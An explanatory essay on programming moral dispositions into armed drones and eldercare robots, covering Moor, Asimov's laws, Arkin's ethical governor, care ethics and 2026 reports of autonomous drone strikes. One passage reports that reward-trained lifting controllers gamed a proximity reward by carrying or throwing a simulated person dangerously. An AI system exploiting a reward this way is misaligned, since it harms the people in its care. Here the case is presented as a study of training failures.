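# Moral programming for military robots and eldercare robots

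## The two kinds of robot and what it means to program morality

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that can take moral considerations into account when they act. Many of its worked examples involve two kinds of robot. Armed robots find and attack targets for a military force. Eldercare robots give old people reminders, fetch things for them, keep them company and, so far only in the laboratory, lift them out of bed. The designers of both have to decide in advance how the robot will act when an order, the law, the risk of harm and a person's own wishes conflict.

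Suppose an armed drone finds the fighters its commanders are targeting, but they are at a funeral. Should it fire? Does the funeral matter if everyone there is a fighter, and could the drone determine that from the air? Suppose a robot in a care home brings a resident her pills and she refuses them. Should it ask again in an hour, leave her alone, or tell the nurse? How much should that depend on what the pills are for?

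### Machine ethics and the ethics of using robots

Machine ethics is about how a robot should choose between the actions open to it once it is switched on. Whether an army should send armed robots to war at all, or a care home should buy a machine instead of hiring staff, is a separate question about what people ought to do with robots.

Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Navy's research office, discuss both the ethics of use and machine ethics. They consider the objection that robot soldiers would tempt leaders into war by sparing their own side casualties. This objection belongs to the ethics of use because no change to a robot's software could answer it. They also ask how a robot could recognise that a medic holding a knife over a fallen fighter is not about to hurt him, which is a problem for machine ethics.

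In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor sorted machines by how much ethics they contain. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have good or bad effects, even a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has safety or honesty built into its design, like a cash machine that checks the balance and pays out the right sum. An explicit ethical agent has general principles, applies them to many kinds of situation and can work out a reasonable answer when they conflict. A full ethical agent can do the same but also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (roughly, thoughts that are about something), and the standard example is a normal adult human. Moor thought implicit agents were too modest a goal and full agents too ambitious for the time being, so he wanted researchers to aim for explicit agents, which would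 act because of ethical principles and not merely in line with them.

According to Moor, people can have good reason to make a decision themselves even when a robot is competent to make it. For example, a woman might reasonably prefer to choose her next meal, even if a robot were perfectly able to decide what she should have.

### Written rules, learned conduct and dispositions

If a robot works in a narrow enough setting, its designers can foresee every option it will face and program the right response to each. Lin and colleagues call this operational morality. It is no longer enough when the robot has more freedom or encounters conditions its designers did not expect. The robot then needs some capacity to assess moral considerations itself, and the report describes two ways to provide it.

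The top-down approach starts from an ethical theory or code. The designer works out what a computer would need in order to apply it, then writes the algorithm. Armed forces already have a starting point because they operate under written law. Even a simple rule against harm is hard to apply, though, because the robot must understand a lot about context to get the right result, as the example of the medic with the knife shows. If the theory tells the robot to add up consequences, the robot may also not finish the calculation in the time it has.

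In the bottom-up approach, the robot learns acceptable conduct by trial and error, somewhat as a child does, instead of following a written principle. The designer puts it in varied situations and rewards it when it acts acceptably. Lin and colleagues thought this worked best where there was one clear goal. With several goals or confusing information, a learned system is less likely to arrive at a clear choice, and a neural network's choices come with no explanation. They recommended a hybrid of fixed rules and learning, though they judged the learning techniques of 2008 too rudimentary for anything like a moral education. That judgment is now dated, since engineers train robots to do things that nobody could program by hand.

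Both ways can produce a moral disposition, which is a stable tendency of a system to act in a certain way across many situations, such as holding fire when in doubt. A single rule is narrower, since it specifies only what to do when a particular condition holds. Two aircraft might share the rule to attack only combatants, but one fires when its software estimates a 60 per cent chance that a figure is a combatant, and the other waits for 95 per cent. Over a thousand encounters, they would behave very differently despite having the same rule. A disposition also extends to cases that no rule covers. It may come from a rule, a threshold, a training process or some mixture of these, so the term describes what the system reliably does, not how its makers achieved it.

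Lin and colleagues come close to this idea through virtue ethics, the tradition that judges an agent's character before its individual acts. They describe character as a tendency to perform certain roles, well or badly, and note that a soldier's virtues differ from an auditor's. They advise programming a "virtuous partial character" and making sure the robot only enters situations where that character works. The second step matters as much as the first, because a disposition suited to one setting may do harm in another.

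### Why Asimov's laws fail as a specification

The best-known rules for robots are the three laws in Isaac Asimov's fiction. First, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Second, it must obey human orders unless that breaks the first law. Third, it must protect itself unless that breaks either of the first two.

Susan and Michael Anderson, a philosopher and a computer scientist who built an early medication-reminding robot, explain the trouble with Asimov's three laws in Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, using his story *The Bicentennial Man* (1976). Human bullies order a robot to take itself apart. The second law requires it to obey. It cannot fight them off without hurting them, which the first law forbids, and the third law, self-protection, ranks below both. So the robot must destroy itself. Under the three laws, the authority of the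 person giving the order and the reason for it are irrelevant.

The first law's clause about inaction also causes problems. Moor notes that it might oblige robots to roam the world preventing harm, or to interfere with any plan that carried some risk. A care robot following the clause literally would have grounds to force pills on a resident who refused them. Deleting the clause does not help much. As Lin and colleagues observe, a robot could then start an automatic firing sequence, watch a bystander wander into the line of fire and do nothing, because no law would require it to stop. The first law is useless for an armed robot anyway, since it prohibits injuring people, which is part of the robot's job.

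### The standards each robot has to meet

Designers of armed robots have existing rules to work from. The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, are the international rules on conduct in armed conflict. Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when and how its members may use force in a given mission, and they can be stricter than the law. Lin and colleagues proposed that robots follow these two sets of rules in place of a complete morality, so that engineers would not have to settle larger arguments in ethics.

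Programming morality into a military robot mostly means programming it to follow two legal duties, distinction and proportionality. Distinction is the duty to tell combatants from civilians and to attack only combatants. It is easy to confuse with target identification, the perceptual step of recognising what an object is. A system may be excellent at recognising trucks but unable to tell whose they are. Proportionality is the duty not to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military gain. Lin and colleagues use the word in an older sense from just-war theory, which limits an army to the force its goal requires. For example, an army may use artillery to clear a hillside, but not a nuclear weapon. The two senses require different calculations, because a robot could use the least force needed to achieve its goal and still kill too many civilians relative to the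 expected military gain.

Care robots are also subject to law, but their designers usually borrow their moral framework from medical ethics, which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress organised in 1979 around four principles: do good, avoid harm, respect the patient's autonomy, and be fair. Autonomy here means a competent adult's right to make decisions about her own treatment, even bad ones. Fairness applies even in small matters. In the Andersons' example, two residents want the television remote at the same hour, and the robot gives it to the one who missed her programme the day before. The four principles have no fixed ranking, so a designer who adopts them must still decide which takes priority when they conflict, as they do when a patient refuses a dose.

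### What armed robots do in late 2026

Weapons have been able to choose their own targets for decades. Israel's Harpy, which can find and attack radar transmitters without an operator, has been in service since the 1990s (InternetUA, *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль*, 2026). A radar signal is fairly easy to recognise, and civilians in a field do not emit one. Cameras and cheap processors now let small drones choose among visible objects, which is harder technically and morally than finding a radar transmitter.

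In the war in Ukraine, most of this autonomy is still partial. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an August summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that forces had used machine vision at scale only in the last stage of an attack, when the drone locks on to a target an operator has already chosen. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, likewise describes fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration and human oversight as critical in decisions to engage.

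Both sides have gone further in places. A report in June 2026 said that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a test near Chasiv Yar. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to around mid-2024, and the journal still treated the report as unconfirmed in August. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), an opinion article published the week before governments met in Geneva to consider a treaty, says the swarm had ten drones and killed at least two people. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described the method there: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. If that is accurate, the moral judgement lay almost entirely with whoever chose the area. On the Russian side, CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for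 AI-Driven Autonomy* cites Ukrainian analysis of captured V2U drones that selected targets independently and lacked the parts an operator would need to control them.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. Meduza lists evidence that the drone was acting autonomously: it had no antenna for contact with an operator, its group of about six emitted no radio signals, and it carried a small Nvidia computer of a kind that investigators also found in other wrecks. An operator apparently programmed the flight to the station, and the drone then picked a final target that it had been trained to recognise, possibly propane tanks. This account rests on Ukrainian officials and experts, and the Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. If the account is right, the software identified the target, but software that can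 recognise a propane tank cannot necessarily identify the people standing next to it.

In a Swedish trial in January 2026, a small BAE Systems drone showed the same ability under tighter control. It detected several objects on a test range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped its explosive. InternetUA reports that a backup pilot stood by throughout and never intervened. People had defined the mission and set its limits. The drone also relied on a map a human had drawn, according to *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026).

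### What eldercare robots do in late 2026

The care robots in ordinary use do much less. Paro, a robotic seal on sale in Japan since 2005, moves and makes sounds when someone strokes or speaks to it, and care homes use it with residents who have dementia. ElliQ, a tabletop device that New York State began giving to older residents in 2022, starts conversations and reminds its owner to take medicine. The Andersons' robot, a small humanoid called Nao, could walk to a patient with the medication and e-mail its overseer, typically a doctor, when necessary. But it was a demonstration and chose among only a few actions.

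Robots that lift people are still at the laboratory stage. Between 2006 and 2015, several Japanese robots moved people from bed to chair along preset paths while a caregiver lifted their legs and made adjustments. In November 2026, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues reported in *Into My Arms* what they believe to be the first bed-to-wheelchair transfer by a humanoid robot without human intervention. The robot, AIREC, lifted a medical mannequin, 155 cm tall and weighing 15 kg, whose wrists and knees were loosely wrapped to simplify the task. AIREC replayed movements that a program had learned in simulation, at a third of their original speed, without reacting to the mannequin during the lift, and some replays failed.

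The training shows what can go wrong when a robot learns its conduct. For comparison, the team trained a simpler controller whose reward for transport depended only on how close the simulated person was to the wheelchair. Five training runs on the longer of two routes produced one controller that carried the person upside down by the ankles, two that threw the person overhead, one that flipped the person through a full turn, and one that succeeded. The reward did not require the robot to hold on to the person. The team's own method shrinks the transport reward towards zero when the robot's hands and lower arms are much more than 30 cm from the parts of the body they should support. The team chose those points of support partly for comfort. In Moor's terms, AIREC is an implicit ethical agent, because its designers put the consideration for the person into the reward and the robot has no principle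 about comfort or safety that it could apply to a new case.

Miller and colleagues name two barriers to trying this with a person. Holding a 50 kg person would take about 375 newton-metres of torque from each shoulder motor, and AIREC's motors are rated for 220, though stronger ones exist. The team considers safety the more fundamental problem, because there is no guarantee that a typical neural-network controller won't make a dangerous movement when the situation changes slightly, such as when a patient has a spasm.

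## Which dispositions each role calls for

Designers have to decide how they want a robot to behave before they choose how to program it. The best-known proposal for armed robots is to make them more cautious and more law-abiding than human soldiers. Proposals for care robots start from what good human carers do.

### Arkin's case for the robot soldier

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Georgia Tech roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that armed robots could one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, and so kill fewer civilians. He thinks a robot only has to behave more ethically than people would in the same circumstances, and he does not expect it to be perfect.

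His argument starts from self-preservation. A soldier who sees someone in a doorway raise a long object may have a second to decide whether it is a rifle, and waiting could be fatal. A robot has no life to lose, so it can hold fire until it knows more, and its commander can sacrifice it if necessary. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, describes a robot that does not fire when it is not certain enough of its target. It may also act to become more certain, for example by moving closer or looking from another angle.

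Arkin also points out that engineers can leave fear, anger and the wish for revenge out of a robot. He adds a subtler human failing, scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress make new information fit what they already believe. He cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. But a machine can make a similar mistake without stress if its training biases it towards detecting tanks and it labels a tractor as one.

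His other reasons are better sensors, faster processing of information from many sources, and the possibility that a robot working alongside soldiers would report their violations. The first two are abilities, so they would make a well-disposed robot safer but a badly disposed one more dangerous.

Whether a military robot will hold fire at the risk of its own destruction depends on its owners. An army with only a few expensive robots may not want to lose them, and could program them to shoot early. Arkin lists reasons people kill civilians, such as revenge, profit and a desire to dominate, and says that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. But his list also includes error and accident, which require no motive. If the Ukrainian account is right, a drone that felt no anger killed three civilians at the Zaporizhzhia gas station. A commander can also use a robot without these motives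 to take revenge.

### How soldiers behaved in the survey

Arkin's evidence about people comes largely from an anonymous 2006 survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10 per cent reported mistreating noncombatants, which *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Wood, 2007) describes as stealing from them or unnecessarily damaging their property, hitting them or kicking them. Seventeen per cent agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Just under 10 per cent said their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish its mission. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels.

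The table lists each service's answers. The torture figures are from the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, and the rest are from Arkin.

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
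| Would report a comrade for destroying property unnecessarily | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced an ethical situation without knowing how to respond | 28% | 31% |

The survey is useful evidence that anger makes soldiers behave worse, but it is a poor baseline for an armed robot because none of the findings Arkin reports measures how often soldiers shot people they had no right to shoot. Much of the misconduct, such as kicking someone during a house search, was something a drone could not do.

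Attitudes are also weaker evidence than actions. Major General Gale Pollock, the acting surgeon general, told reporters that the troops who had these thoughts did not act on them. That may be true of torture, but it is hard to reconcile with the 10 per cent who reported mistreating civilians.

According to HuffPost, officials said they had picked the units exposed to the most combat, so the results probably overstate misconduct across the whole force. But these units are the right comparison if armies intend to use robots in the heaviest fighting.

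Soldiers can also improve. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) studied a brigade of about 3,500 soldiers in Iraq whose officers led 60- to 90-minute discussions of film clips showing ethical dilemmas. It compared 397 soldiers surveyed before the training with 421 surveyed three to four months after it. The share who reported damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 per cent. Reports of hitting or kicking fell from 6.1 to 3.3 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

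The study had no randomised control group, and soldiers may have under-reported what they did. Still, the later group had seen more combat, which ought to have made its conduct worse. Combat exposure was the strongest predictor of mistreatment, while post-traumatic stress disorder did not predict it once the team accounted for combat. This supports Arkin's view that fighting itself erodes restraint. But the results also mean that an army considering robots should compare them with well-trained soldiers, not with the soldiers of 2006.

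According to Warner and colleagues, 44 per cent of soldiers in the 2006 survey said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant, whereas Arkin's figure implies 55 per cent.

The larger difficulty is that Arkin compares real soldiers with robots that nobody had built. His team assumed that a robot could accurately tell combatants from civilians, but acknowledged that the technology of the time could not do this in most situations. Lin and colleagues thought that doing better than soldiers appeared to be a low standard, given how many violations soldiers commit, but it is low only for a robot that can recognise civilians.

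A fair comparison would also count people's restraint. Arkin cites interviews with 400 American Second World War soldiers, of whom only 15 per cent had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80 per cent had the opportunity. He uses this to show how hard it is to train people to fight. Historians have disputed the figure, but if many soldiers are reluctant to kill, replacing them with robots removes that reluctance along with the anger.

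### What good care asks of a robot

The philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe bases her standard on care ethics, which starts from relationships and the responsibilities people have within them. In *Service robots, care ethics, and design* (2016), she sets out a method called care-centred value-sensitive design. Designers first observe how people carry out a task and who is responsible for each part. They then work out how the robot would change the task, compare the two versions of the task and adjust the design.

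The comparison uses four values from the political theorist Joan Tronto. Attentiveness is noticing another person's need and, as *Care ethics and the transformation of care* explains, understanding that it makes a moral claim on the carer. Responsibility is taking on the task of making sure someone meets the need. Competence is doing the work well. Responsiveness, which van Wynsberghe also calls reciprocity, concerns how the person receiving care reacts to it, and this reaction should influence what happens next.

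Van Wynsberghe designed the method to examine the ethics of designers, users and regulators, not the robot's own, so treating the four values as dispositions for a robot goes further than she does. Responsibility does not fully transfer to a robot. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015) say in *When Should We Use Care Robots?* that good care requires a moral agent capable of taking responsibility. A robot without that capacity can at most make sure that a person stays responsible.

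A lifting robot is competent if it raises a person at a safe angle and speed, with the right amount of force. It is attentive if it notices that the person has gone pale or stiffened, and responsive if it adjusts the lift to that reaction and stops when the person says stop. AIREC, the laboratory robot that replayed its movements without reacting to the mannequin, had some competence but no responsiveness. The robot should lift only when a carer knows about the lift and can intervene, so that a human remains responsible for it.

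When a nurse lifts a patient from bed to chair, the nurse can check the patient's condition and make eye contact, and the patient learns whether she can trust the nurse. That trust matters later, when the patient has to be honest about her symptoms or take her medicine. In *Understanding the complexity of care in context*, van Wynsberghe compares two Japanese machines. RI-MAN lifts the patient by itself, so the nurse loses this contact, and the patient may come to trust the robot instead of the staff. HAL is a powered suit that the nurse wears. It takes some of the weight while nurse and patient still deal with each other directly. Van Wynsberghe prefers HAL in hospitals and nursing homes, but suggests that RI-MAN might suit a private home.

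In her account of existing practice, a nurse using an ordinary mechanical hoist watches the remote control while the patient hangs too high for eye contact. A robot that replaced the hoist might take little human attention away from the patient, who was not getting much.

A competent reminder robot offers the right drug and dose at the right time. An attentive one notices when the resident is asleep, has a visitor or seems more confused than usual. A responsive one asks why she refused a pill and acts on the answer. If the pill makes her dizzy, for example, the robot should tell the nurse, because repeating the reminder won't help. To be responsible, the robot must report a missed dose to a particular person whose job is to deal with it. Similarly, in Van Wynsberghe's design for a robot that collects urine samples on a children's cancer ward, a nurse has to confirm that she is there before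 the robot goes in, and she decides what happens to the sample afterwards.

### Patience, privacy and refusal

A care robot also needs patience, because an old person may take several minutes to stand up or ask the same question ten times in an hour. A machine can easily repeat an answer without getting irritated. Patience also requires the robot to slow down, which conflicts with any target its owners set for how many residents it serves in a shift.

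Privacy can conflict with attentiveness. Van Wynsberghe describes a carer drawing a curtain round a patient before bathing her. A robot that relies on a camera may see what the curtain is meant to hide, so its designers have to decide what it can stop watching or recording without becoming unsafe.

Respect for a competent person's refusal should limit an eldercare robot's other dispositions. In Eindhoven University of Technology's *The dilemmas of a care robot in the home*, the ethicist Lambèr Royakkers warns that robots could become authoritarian if they do not accept a refusal of medication. A robot could coerce someone without physical force, for example by repeating a reminder every five minutes until the person gave in. A better disposition is to ask again once, make sure the person understands what the pill is for, and tell the nurse if missing it is dangerous.

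The person's wishes also affect which kind of care is better. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe point out that some people see being lifted as a moment of human contact, while others just want to get to the wheelchair and would prefer a machine. They think both views are reasonable and would generally let the person choose, but they worry that cost pressures will remove the option of a human carer. They also accept limits on following a person's wishes. Nursing homes have rules and other residents to consider, and we may not want a robot to lower a competent person over a high balcony because she asked, which a human helper who respected her autonomy would also refuse to do.

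### When in doubt

The table lists the dispositions each role requires. In practice, an eldercare robot may have mixed loyalties, because it looks after a resident but may belong to the family or care home.

| | Armed robot | Eldercare robot |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it serves | The force that deploys it, within the laws of war | The old person, under a nurse's or doctor's oversight |
| Whether it may be partial | No: civilians and wounded fighters on the other side have the same legal protection | Yes, towards her wishes and interests, but not by treating other residents unfairly |
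| What doubt should make it do | Hold fire, look again, ask its commander | Ask her, then call for help; avoid using force |
| What inaction costs | Usually a missed target; sometimes the lives of people under attack | Often little; after a fall, possibly her life |
| How much discretion it has | Little in choosing targets, much more in holding fire | Considerable over timing and manner, very little to override a competent refusal |

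The philosopher Peter Asaro argues in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* that robot ethics should primarily prevent robots from doing harm. For a weapon, this supports a default of doing nothing when in doubt. International law also supports this default. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds most states but not the United States, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian.

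Some arithmetic shows why holding fire by default suits a weapon. Suppose that wrongly shooting a civilian is 19 times as bad as wrongly sparing a fighter, and that *p* is the probability that the person ahead is a fighter. The expected harm is 19(1 − *p*) from firing and *p* from holding fire, so firing does less harm only if *p* is above 95 per cent. If shooting a civilian were only one and a half times as bad, the threshold would fall to 60 per cent. The law does not trade off civilian lives in this way, but a designer who sets a firing threshold implicitly makes a similar comparison.

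Suppose a care robot finds a woman lying on her bedroom floor. She may have fallen, or she may be looking for an earring under the bed. If the robot does nothing and she has broken her hip, she could lie there for hours, and dehydration, cold or muscle damage could kill her. If it calls a nurse and the woman is fine, the nurse wastes a few minutes and the woman may be annoyed. If missing a real fall is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the robot should call whenever it estimates the probability of a fall to be above 1 per cent.

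A robot that is equally cautious about harming people in both roles would need near certainty before firing but only a slight suspicion before calling for help. If a care robot suspects that a woman has fallen, it can speak to her first. If she is competent and says she is fine, it should usually believe her. If she doesn't answer, it should call for help at once. It should not start lifting her, because moving someone with a broken hip can make the injury worse. The low threshold applies only to asking and calling, which are easy to undo.

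Holding fire can also endanger people. If a truck full of explosives drives towards a checkpoint guarded by a robot, the people behind the checkpoint could die while the robot waits for certainty. The training that Warner and colleagues studied taught soldiers that they always have the right to protect themselves. A robot doesn't need that right for its own sake, but it may have people to protect. Arkin's argument is therefore stronger when the robot is alone than when it is defending someone.

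### Whether obeying the law is enough

Arkin largely treats humane conduct as lawful conduct. He wants robots that follow the laws of war more reliably than soldiers do, and he expects them to treat people more humanely as a result. His argument can be extended to say that obeying these laws amounts to compassion, because the people who wrote them built compassion for civilians and the wounded into them. A robot could then act compassionately without feeling anything, and whether it also needs the feeling is a question about consciousness.

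A wounded fighter who can no longer fight is not a lawful target and has a right to medical care, which is what a compassionate enemy would want for him. The rule protects him even when his captors feel no compassion. A robot that stops shooting at him and flies away has met only part of the duty. Someone must still get him care, so the robot should at least report where he is.

But the law also permits attacks that a compassionate soldier would not make. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, chose not to shoot at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. The man was a combatant, so shooting him would have been lawful. A robot that fired whenever the law and its orders allowed would have shot him.

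Commanders can close some of this gap through their rules of engagement, for example by banning attacks on funerals. Such rules only cover situations that someone has anticipated, and the trousers case is unlikely to be one of them. On the other hand, commanders would find it hard to rely on a robot that could spare people on a whim, and soldiers show mercy unevenly. Law-abidingness is not the same as compassion, but it is a sensible minimum for an armed robot and, given the survey, would be a real improvement on how some units behave.

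### Whether one character could serve both

The two roles share some dispositions. Both robots should stay calm when provoked, avoid physical acts they cannot undo, ask for help when they cannot handle a situation, and report honestly to their overseer. Amanda Sharkey, whose work on dignity Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe discuss, notes that robots, unlike human carers, do not become rude from tiredness or overwork, which resembles Arkin's point about soldiers. A care robot should treat a resident with dementia just as gently after the resident hits it, and a village should be no less safe after a military robot's unit has lost a soldier.

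Arkin and colleagues believe that their design for restraining armed robots would also suit homes and hospitals. The same software might well check proposed actions in either place, but it would have to enforce different dispositions. A care robot that, like a soldier, held back until it had better evidence might fail to help a woman who had fallen. An armed robot as partial to its own unit as a carer is to a patient might put the unit's safety above the lives of civilians.

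Even within care, one fixed character may not be enough. *From care practices to speculative vignettes* (2024) noted that no known empirical study had followed van Wynsberghe's method. A Delft thesis of January 2026, *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, has since applied a version of it with engineers at a robotics company. Twenty care receivers, caregivers and managers evaluated the robot, and their judgements of the same behaviour differed between care settings. The study is too small to show how common such differences are, but it suggests that a disposition that works in one care home may need adjusting in another.

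Some robots would have to combine the roles. Lin and colleagues mention the Battlefield Extraction Assist Robot, or BEAR, which carries injured soldiers out of combat. It needs a carer's readiness to help someone on the ground, and a soldier's impartiality if the nearest casualty is an enemy. If engineers gave it a gun to defend the person it was carrying, a disposition to protect that person could lead it to shoot anyone who came close, including a medic.

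## A filter that blocks unlawful attacks

Arkin tried to make armed robots obey the laws of war by adding separate software, which he called the ethical governor, that could stop them from firing. The US Army paid for the three-year project. Its final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), described the aim as an artificial "conscience" that limits what a robot does.

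The team built the governor as a proof of concept and ran it only in simulation. Arkin told Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that he had not intended the system for use in the field and that it was just one possible approach.

### Between the controller and the weapon

A robot's controller is the software that turns sensor data into actions, such as banking left or releasing a missile. The governor sits between the controller and the weapon and receives every attack the controller proposes. Its last part, the lethality permitter, either passes the command on or replaces it with something harmless. Engineers can add the governor to an existing robot without rebuilding the controller. Arkin took the name from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe limits.

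Arkin and colleagues state the requirement formally. Let P be the set of all responses the robot could make in a situation, and let U be the subset of lethal responses that break the rules. Then:

ρ ∉ U for every response ρ in P that the robot carries out.

The robot may not execute any lethal response that is unethical. If the controller proposes a response in U, the governor must replace it with an acceptable alternative or with the null response, which means not attacking. A robot that never fired would satisfy this condition. Working out which responses belong in U is the difficult part, and the governor needs rules and evidence to do it.

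### Rules and evidence

The governor stores each rule as a record called a constraint. The table lists each record's seven fields, using the rule that protects a cemetery as an example.

| Field | What it records | The cemetery rule |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Whether the rule forbids an attack or requires one | Prohibition |
| Origin | Where the rule comes from | Laws of war |
| Active | Whether the rule applies on this mission | Yes |
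| Short description | A label for people to read | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | The law or order in detail | Bans attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
| Classification | The principle behind the rule, such as proportionality, which sets the order of checking | Blank in the published example |
| Logical form | The condition the software tests | Target identified AND target near a cultural landmark |

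Rules from the laws of war go into a long-term memory, because they apply on every mission and seldom change. The rules of engagement for the current mission go into a short-term memory. Changing the long-term memory requires two-key permission, so one person alone cannot delete the ban on attacking hospitals. The long-term memory holds only prohibitions. Obligations to attack, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged", come from the rules of engagement, which the two-key safeguard does not cover.

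The evidence comes from sensors, maps, mission orders and outside intelligence. One part of the governor turns it into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (the area where the orders allow attacks) or "the target is near a medical facility". It recomputes these statements each time the controller proposes an action. The robot's perception system also classifies each possible target, for example as a combatant, and gives a number for how certain the classification is.

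The governor then goes through these steps:

1. It considers an attack only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, a military need exists and someone has accepted responsibility.
2. It compares the certainty of the identification with a threshold that people set before the mission. If the certainty is too low, the robot does not attack.
3. It checks every active prohibition. A single one that applies blocks the attack. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot notifies friendly forces so that they can take him prisoner.
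4. It looks for an obligation to attack. If it finds none, the robot carries on with its mission.
5. It searches for a way of attacking that keeps the expected harm within limits. If there is none, it blocks the attack.
6. It lets the attack through.

Prohibitions come first, so no order to attack can override one. The fourth step makes holding fire the default, since legal permission alone is not enough for an attack. But no step in the governor allows for mercy, so it would not have spared Orwell's half-dressed soldier if its orders required an attack.

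### The funeral

Arkin and colleagues tested the governor on a scenario loosely based on a real event. A simulated drone patrols a set route with orders to attack groups of soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two kill zones. In one zone, it finds a gathering of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The team had set the controller to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have an attack to block.

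The evidence includes statements that the drone has identified the target and that the target is a muster, inside the kill zone, and near a cultural landmark. The landmark statement is included because the team had classed the cemetery as protected cultural property. Together with the identification, it meets the condition in the cemetery rule, so the governor suppresses the attack without evaluating obligation or proportionality, and the drone resumes its patrol. The governor sends the rule that blocked the attack to the robot's planning software so that the commander can learn the reason.

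The result is humane, but none of the rules that produced it mentions mourners or burials. If the soldiers had held the service in an open field, the same drone could have attacked them, provided its orders required this and the expected harm was acceptable. The drone would not have attacked a machine-gun crew firing from behind the gravestones, although the law can permit an attack on cultural property that the enemy is using to fight.

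Better rules could fix both cases, but someone has to think of them first. A rule about funerals would also need software that can distinguish a funeral from other gatherings, probably from the air.

Missing evidence is more dangerous than a missing rule. The governor needs evidence that the target is a combatant, but it doesn't need evidence that there is no hospital nearby. It decides that a prohibition doesn't apply when the prohibition's condition is false. If the software counts a missing statement as false, as simple logic programs often do, it will treat a clinic that opened last week and isn't on the map as if it didn't exist. Designers could reverse this by requiring recent confirmation that the blast area contains no medical facility. The robot would then attack less often, which its owners might not accept.

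### The search for a proportionate attack

If no prohibition rules out the attack and an obligation applies, the governor chooses a weapon and a release position, the point where the drone fires or drops it. It starts with the most effective weapon and checks every position from which that weapon would destroy the target. It rejects positions that would break a prohibition, such as those where the blast would damage a hospital. It estimates the damage to buildings and the casualties for each remaining position, and keeps the one with the least harm. If that harm is still too great, or no lawful position exists, it tries a less effective weapon, and it blocks the attack if there are none left to try.

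A table sets the limit on collateral damage. A person rates the target's military necessity, or how important it is to destroy the target, from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 allows no collateral damage, 2 allows low damage, 3 and 4 allow medium, and 5 allows high. The team made up these values for the demonstration.

In a second scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The rules of engagement require it to attack convoys. According to the prototype's invented statistics, a Hellfire missile is 20 per cent effective against a small convoy and can harm civilians within 20 feet, while a guided bomb is 90 per cent effective and can harm them within 2,000 feet. The governor rejects positions from which the bomb would damage the hospital or the apartments and finds one that spares both, so the attack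 goes ahead, although it may kill anyone in the taxi.

Nathan Wood (2026) points out in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that the law allows an army to attack a military target knowing that civilians will be harmed, as long as the army minimises the harm and the attack is proportionate. A governor that worked perfectly would therefore still approve some attacks that kill civilians.

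The search stops at the first weapon that passes. It finds the least harmful way to use that weapon but doesn't check whether a smaller one would achieve the aim with fewer deaths. This is a flaw because the First Additional Protocol requires attackers to choose their means with a view to minimising civilian harm. A better version would compare all the weapons that could achieve the aim.

### Whether software can tell who is a civilian

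Every step after the second depends on accurate target identification. Arkin's team admitted that this was mostly not yet possible and left the problem for others to solve.

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who wants a ban on autonomous targeting, calls the governor a "back-end system" in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012) because it has no sensors and relies entirely on information from systems that nobody had built. He goes too far in saying it has no inference engine, because the prototype contained a logic interpreter that applied the rules to the evidence. But that evidence came from a simulator, so the tests showed only that the logic worked when the facts were right.

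According to Sharkey, robots lack three things they need to comply with the duty of distinction. The first is adequate sensing. He wrote in 2012 that a robot might be able to detect that something was a human, but not much else. This is now dated, since image software can recognise many kinds of vehicle, weapon and clothing.

The second is a definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code. The First Additional Protocol defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. As *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains, civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. A farmer may be a lawful target while he fires a mortar and a protected civilian the next day, even though he is wearing the same clothes in the same field.

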